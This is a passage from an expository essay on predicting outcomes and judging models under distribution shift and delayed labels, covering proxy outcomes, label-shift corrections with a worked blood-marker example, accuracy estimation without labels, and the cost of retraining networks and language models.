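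*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the usual delay before an outcome is known at several days for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and years for some clinical outcomes. Consumer loan outcomes take 12 to 36 months, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). Some outcomes are never observed. For example, a bank that turns down an applicant doesn't learn whether she would have repaid.

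A delay in observing outcomes matters more when their level is changing quickly. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the delay by the duration of the drift, and treats a ratio of 0.25 as safe and a ratio of 2 as unsafe. If a level rises steadily by 3 over 100 days, then at the end of the rise an outcome that is 25 days old is 0.75 too low on average, and one that is 100 days old is 3 too low. After a single drift, delayed outcomes eventually reflect the new level, but they remain out of date if the level keeps changing faster than they arrive.

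Detectors also take longer to flag a decline in performance when outcomes arrive late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a detector that fires when a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, falls by more than 5%. The detector fired soon after the decline began when outcomes were immediate, several steps later when they were delayed by a week, and never when they were delayed by a month. However, the simulation lasted only 20 steps and a month took up 18 of them, so almost no outcomes arrived before the one-month simulation ended.

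A forecaster who can't wait for the outcome may be able to use an earlier one that is related to it. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, consider an outcome Y₂ that takes two years to observe and a proxy Y₁ that takes one. They compare three ways to predict Y₂ for people who arrive today:

- Standard: learn Y₂ from background data X, using people who arrived two years ago.
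- Proxy: learn Y₁ from X, using people who arrived one year ago.
- Hybrid: learn Y₂ from both Y₁ and X in the older group, use that rule to fill in Y₂ for the newer group, and then learn the filled-in values from X.

They assume that the distribution changes every year through many small random shocks, which average zero and have no momentum. If the shocks have the same strength κ each year, the mean squared errors in estimating the expected outcome are approximately

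standard: κ Var(Y₂|X) + κ Var(Y₂|X)

hybrid: κ Var(Y₂|Y₁, X) + κ Var(Y₂|X)

The last term comes from the most recent year's shock, which affects every method equally. If Y₁ explains 60% of the variance that X leaves unexplained, the hybrid's error is 30% lower than the standard method's, and even a perfect proxy would only halve the standard method's error.

For asylum seekers in the Netherlands, the hybrid's mean squared error was 20–25% lower than either alternative's. But the outcome was the share of time employed over two years, and the proxy was the same share over the first year, so the proxy made up half of the outcome. Few forecasters will have such a good proxy. The hybrid also assumes that recent conditions will persist. If last year's arrivals came during a pandemic and conditions have since returned to normal, the standard method may do better because it ignores those arrivals.

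### Judging a model without outcomes

When outcomes are missing, the forecaster still has the new inputs. Suppose a blood marker is high in 80% of patients with a disease and in 5% of those without it, and 10% of patients have the disease. The marker is high in 12.5% of patients, and 64% of the patients with a high marker have the disease. A model that predicts disease whenever the marker is high is right for 93.5% of all patients.

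At a new clinic, the marker is high in 27.5% of patients, and no diagnoses are available yet. At least three explanations fit these data equally well.

| What is different at the new clinic | Patients with the disease | Chance of disease if the marker is high | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease is more common (label shift) | 30% | 87% | 90.5% |
| High markers are more common, but the risk at each level is the same (covariate shift) | 19% | 64% | 88.4% |
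| The marker is high in 22% of healthy patients | 10% | 29% | 78.5% |

Any method that uses only the old data and the new inputs must give the same estimate in all three cases, so it will be wrong in at least two. For example, some monitoring tools estimate accuracy by averaging the model's confidence in its predictions. Here that gives 88.4%, which is right under covariate shift but ten points too high if the marker has become less specific. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that such estimates typically overstate accuracy after concept drift.

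Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about the model or the shift, the old data and new inputs determine a model's accuracy on the new distribution only if they also determine the new P(Y|X). Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best predictor.

They also propose a practical method for estimating a model's error rate on new cases. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases, then uses the share of new cases below the same threshold as the estimate. On image and language benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Their theorem implies that the method must fail on some shifts, and a user can't determine from the benchmarks whether hers is one of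 them.

Adjusting for a shift under the wrong assumption can be worse than not adjusting. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, tested two estimators, importance weighting and optimal transport, on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. Optimal transport, as they use it, assumes that the recorded inputs changed while the customers stayed the same. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed departures and false alarms.

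| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A software fault recorded zero activity for half of them | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Leest and colleagues suggest tracking faults in the data pipeline so that engineers can reproduce them on old data with known outcomes. In tests with simulated faults, this method generally improved the estimates. It can't detect whether customers with the same habits have become more likely to leave.

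### When class frequencies change

A location shift in a linear model adds the same amount to every outcome. The closest equivalent in classification is label shift, which leaves P(X|Y) unchanged. The correction for it follows from Bayes' rule. With new frequencies P′(y), the new probability of class y is proportional to P′(y)P(x|y). Since P(x|y) is unchanged, it equals P(y|x)P(x)/P(y), and P(x) cancels because it is the same for every class. So

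P′(y|x) = [P′(y)/P(y)] P(y|x) / Σⱼ [P′(j)/P(j)] P(j|x)

If the disease frequency rises from 10% to 30%, the forecaster multiplies the probability of disease by 3 and the probability of no disease by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. For a patient with a high marker, this gives 0.64 × 3 = 1.92 and 0.36 × 0.78 = 0.28, so the new probability of disease is 1.92/(1.92 + 0.28), or 87%. For a patient with a normal marker, the probability rises from 2.3% to 8.3%.

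This correction adds 1.35 to the log-odds of every prediction, so it is a kind of intercept correction. An ordinary intercept correction would not work as well. The old model's predictions average 19.3% at the new clinic, where the true rate is 30%, so the forecaster would add 10.7 percentage points to each one. The average would then be right, but the predictions would be 75% and 13% instead of 87% and 8.3%.

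Under label shift, she can also make the correction before she sees any outcomes. If π is the new frequency, the marker is high in a share 0.8π + 0.05(1 − π) of patients. Setting this to 0.275 gives π = 0.3. For models with many inputs, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, describe an older procedure by Saerens and colleagues:

1. Start with the training frequencies.
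2. Correct every prediction with the formula above.
3. Average the corrected predictions to get new frequencies.
4. Repeat until the frequencies settle.

In this example the estimates are 19%, 25% and 28% after the first three rounds, and they approach 30%.

The procedure needs well-calibrated predictions. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that, when nothing has shifted, the procedure returns the original frequencies only if the model's average predictions equal them. If 10% of patients have the disease but the model predicts 15% on average, the procedure would therefore report an increase that never happened. Zhang and colleagues' method, which starts from the most confident predictions, needs a weaker form of calibration. It beat the older procedure on two image datasets, though only under shifts that kept P(X|Y)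 fixed.

If P(X|Y) changes, the correction can make predictions worse. Suppose the disease still affects 10% of patients, but the marker is now high in 22% of healthy ones. The marker is again high in 27.5% of all patients, so the procedure again estimates that 30% have the disease and raises the prediction for a high marker from 64% to 87%. The true figure is 29%, so the correction increases the error from 35 percentage points to 58.

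*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) treats the standard correction as a special case. The general correction also multiplies each class's weight by how much more common the observed inputs have become within that class. For healthy patients with a high marker, this factor is 0.217/0.05 = 4.33. The two weights are then 0.64 and 0.36 × 4.33 = 1.56, which give the correct 29%. But the forecaster can't calculate the factor without some diagnoses from the new clinic.

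Such changes are common in medicine. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn that a new scanner can change a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in disease frequency. They propose estimating the new frequency, resampling the old images to match it, and testing whether the image features still differ. If they do, something besides the frequency has changed. With 250 mammography exams, nearly all the tests on image features detected at least 80% of scanner changes, while a test on the model's outputs detected 25%.

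The check relies on many features. With only one yes-or-no marker it would be useless, because every share of high markers between 5% and 80% is consistent with some disease frequency.

Small changes in P(X|Y) may be tolerable. *RLSbench* (2023) compared methods on data where both the class frequencies and P(X|Y) changed, and reweighting still gave significant gains. A new definition of the outcome is harder to handle. Butler and colleagues cite the move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria, which replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ dysfunction. This changed both which patients counted as cases and how many did.

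### Many users and sites at once

Even when outcomes arrive promptly, they may be of little help in predicting the next case if it comes from somewhere else. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) gives the example of a company whose customers become more likely to leave in some states and less likely in others. Suppose 20% of customers used to leave in each of two equally large states, and the rate is now 30% in one and 10% in the other. If the company still forecasts 20% for both, its average error is zero, although each state's forecast is off by 10 percentage points.

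Correcting each state separately would fix this, but it takes more data than the single recent error an economic forecaster might use. When the forecast is 20% and the outcome is yes or no, each error is either +80 or −20 points. Averaging n errors from the state with the higher rate gives a correction with variance 0.21/n. The correction removes a squared bias of 0.01, so it helps on average only with more than 21 outcomes. If the company also splits its customers by age and type of contract, many groups will be smaller than that.

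The same paper offers a way to estimate such changes without new outcomes. It assumes that the outcome and a few inputs, such as the state, shift together, while the other inputs keep the same distribution given the outcome and those few inputs. If the other inputs are only weakly correlated, the new inputs are enough to identify the change. This assumption is weaker than label shift, but a fault that changed how every input was recorded would still violate it and make the estimate wrong.

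Grouping cases by date can restore a single ordered series, at least for a model's average accuracy. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) scored 19 open language models on 12 dated datasets and forecast each model's next score. Using the previous year's score as the forecast gave about a third less error than using the average of all past years. With monthly scores, it gave about a fifth less. The econometric advice to favour recent outcomes therefore also works here.

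Users can learn from these forecasts that a model is getting worse, but not which of its answers are wrong. Using last month's score as the forecast also didn't help users choose the best model, because much of the change in scores was common to all the models.

### Networks without a long-run mean

Hendry's error taxonomy separates errors in a long-run mean from errors in a slope. A network that classifies X-rays has no long-run mean, because it doesn't describe the path of an outcome over time. Its weights aren't slopes with a fixed meaning either, because different weights can compute the same function. (Forecasting networks that subtract the recent level of a series are a partial exception.)

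A cruder split of the error is possible for any model:

y − f̂(x) = [f′(x) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f\*(x)] + [f\*(x) − f̂(x)] + ε

Here f and f′ are the true relations before and after the break, f\* is the best approximation the model could reach with unlimited training data, and f̂ is the trained model. The bracketed terms are the errors from the break, misspecification and limited data. Only the noise ε is sure to average zero in a new environment.

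Suppose y = x² + ε, where x has mean 0 and variance 1 in training. The best-fitting straight line is y = 1, and its errors average zero. If the mean of x moves to 2, y averages 5, so the line's forecasts are too low by 4 on average, even though the relation between x and y hasn't changed. A flexible network would learn the curve where it had training data, but it could make the same kind of error outside that range. A persistent bias in a network's predictions therefore doesn't show that the equation for the outcome has changed.

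"Causal variable" is also hard to define for a network. A pixel isn't a cause of a diagnosis, and the features that a network builds from pixels can change when it is retrained. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained networks to tell male from female students in American yearbook photos and mapped which pixels most affected the output. For a convolutional network, which builds its features from small patches of an image, these pixels were scattered over the cheeks and mouth when the training photos ended in 1950. They were concentrated at the eyes when the photos ended in 1970. These results suggest that the network's "variables" depend on where the training period ends, although such maps don't show what the network computes.

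Even the named columns in benchmark comparisons of causal features can change in meaning over time. Cai and Ye (2025) give the example of salary in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*. A salary of £30,000 is above average when the mean is £25,000 but below average when the mean is £35,000. If landlords choose tenants who earn more than others, the same salary affects an applicant's chances differently in the two periods.

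One method rescales and shifts each column and adjusts its skewness by amounts that a small network computes from the date. This resembles removing the current level of a series. It suits inputs whose effect depends on their value relative to that level, but some inputs matter in absolute terms. For example, whether someone can afford a fixed monthly payment depends on their actual salary. Because the adjustments depend on the date, they extend past patterns and would not respond to a sudden break.

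### The cost of updating

An economist can re-estimate a small regression in seconds, but deciding whether to retrain a large network is harder. The most recently trained model is a strong baseline. In Madaan and colleagues' tests on news summarization, a model trained once on old data had a perplexity about 30% higher than one they kept updating. But they also point out that training costs make frequent retraining uneconomic for large models.

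How long a model can go without an update depends on how quickly it loses accuracy. Holzinger and Colletti measured this loss by training each network on all data up to some date and testing it on later periods. On the yearbook photos, the best convolutional networks fell from about 93% accuracy to 79%. The smallest of the simple networks, which treat an image as an unstructured list of pixels, fell from 69% to 62%. They conclude that accuracy falls fastest in the networks that fit the training period best.

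That is true in percentage points, but the convolutional networks were still far more accurate on later photos. Their advantage over guessing, which would be right half the time, shrank by about a third, while the simple network's shrank by slightly more than a third.

The pattern also varied between tasks. Recurrent networks, which read the words in order, started with the lowest errors when predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, but they also worsened the most. Most types of network lost a similar amount, 2.7 to 3.4 points of AUC, when sorting scientific papers by subject. One pretrained text model, DeBERTa-v3, was the steadiest on the reviews but one of the two worst on the papers. The networks differed in size as well as design, so the study can't fully separate the effects of the two.

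Language models learn nothing new after their training cutoff unless someone updates them. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model on each year's web text and tested each model on text from all the other years. The loss grew with the gap between the training and test years, and it grew faster when the test text was newer.

Evidence on finished models is more mixed. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on questions that a language model had written from scientific papers published over 26 months, and found no decline in performance after the training cutoff. On other benchmarks that had shown a decline, it disappeared when a language model rephrased the questions. A drop after the cutoff can therefore depend on how the questions are worded as well as on changes in the world.

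*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), by contrast, describes tests of eight models on medical questions where new evidence had overturned the earlier answer. Accuracy fell sharply, and the models often gave the outdated answer. This change in the correct answer is an example of concept shift. Taken together, the two results plausibly mean that models keep their general ability after the training cutoff, even though some of the facts they learned go out of date.

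Users may not know how old a model's knowledge is. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that a single model can have several partial cutoffs, and that the cutoff dates developers declare can differ from the measured ones by months or years.

Developers can also continue training an existing model on newer text, which costs much less than training a new one. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, did this for six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The usual worry is forgetting, where new training overwrites what a model has already learned. Five of the six improved on questions about news from after their cutoff, and five improved on questions about older news. Average accuracy on 13 general tasks stayed within 0.01 of its original value.

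Many individual answers changed in ways these averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about recent news, the model that improved most corrected 25.3% of its answers but changed another 13.1% from right to wrong. Not all of these new errors reflect lost knowledge, since a model that guessed at random both times would switch from right to wrong on 25% of such questions.

In each new crawl, 60–70% of the web addresses had already appeared in an earlier one. Öncel and colleagues think this repetition is the main reason that older knowledge improved, so their result is weak evidence that training on new material alone would be harmless.

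Economists face a similar choice in deciding how much old data to keep in an estimation window. Thomas and colleagues compared pretraining on all past web text with pretraining on only the last five years. The recent text usually gave better predictions of the next year's web pages and medical papers, but it had no clear advantage for papers from arXiv, a repository of mostly physics, mathematics and computer science. When the number of expert labels for software vulnerabilities was fixed, taking them all from the latest year raised accuracy on the next year's vulnerabilities by 2.63 points on average.

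### What carries over

In both fields, a model that fits past data well can still predict new data poorly. Thomas and colleagues describe an early handwriting competition in which census workers wrote the training digits and high-school students wrote the test digits. Systems with less than 1% error on the census workers' digits did substantially worse on the students'. On the Amazon reviews, the networks that fitted the training years best were among the least accurate on reviews written long enough afterwards.

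Both fields also need feedback to adapt, though sometimes only a little. Thomas and colleagues compared a model trained on recent text with one trained on all the text, and the model with the better test score in the latest year was also better the following year in 97% of cases. At the clinic with the blood marker, no number of records without diagnoses would distinguish the three explanations. Of ten patients with a high marker whose disease status has been confirmed, about nine would have the disease if it had become more common, six if only the inputs had shifted, and three if the marker had become less specific. Ten diagnoses would usually distinguish the first explanation from the third, and a few dozen would distinguish the first from the second. But if a diagnosis takes a year to confirm, the results reflect conditions at the clinic a year ago.
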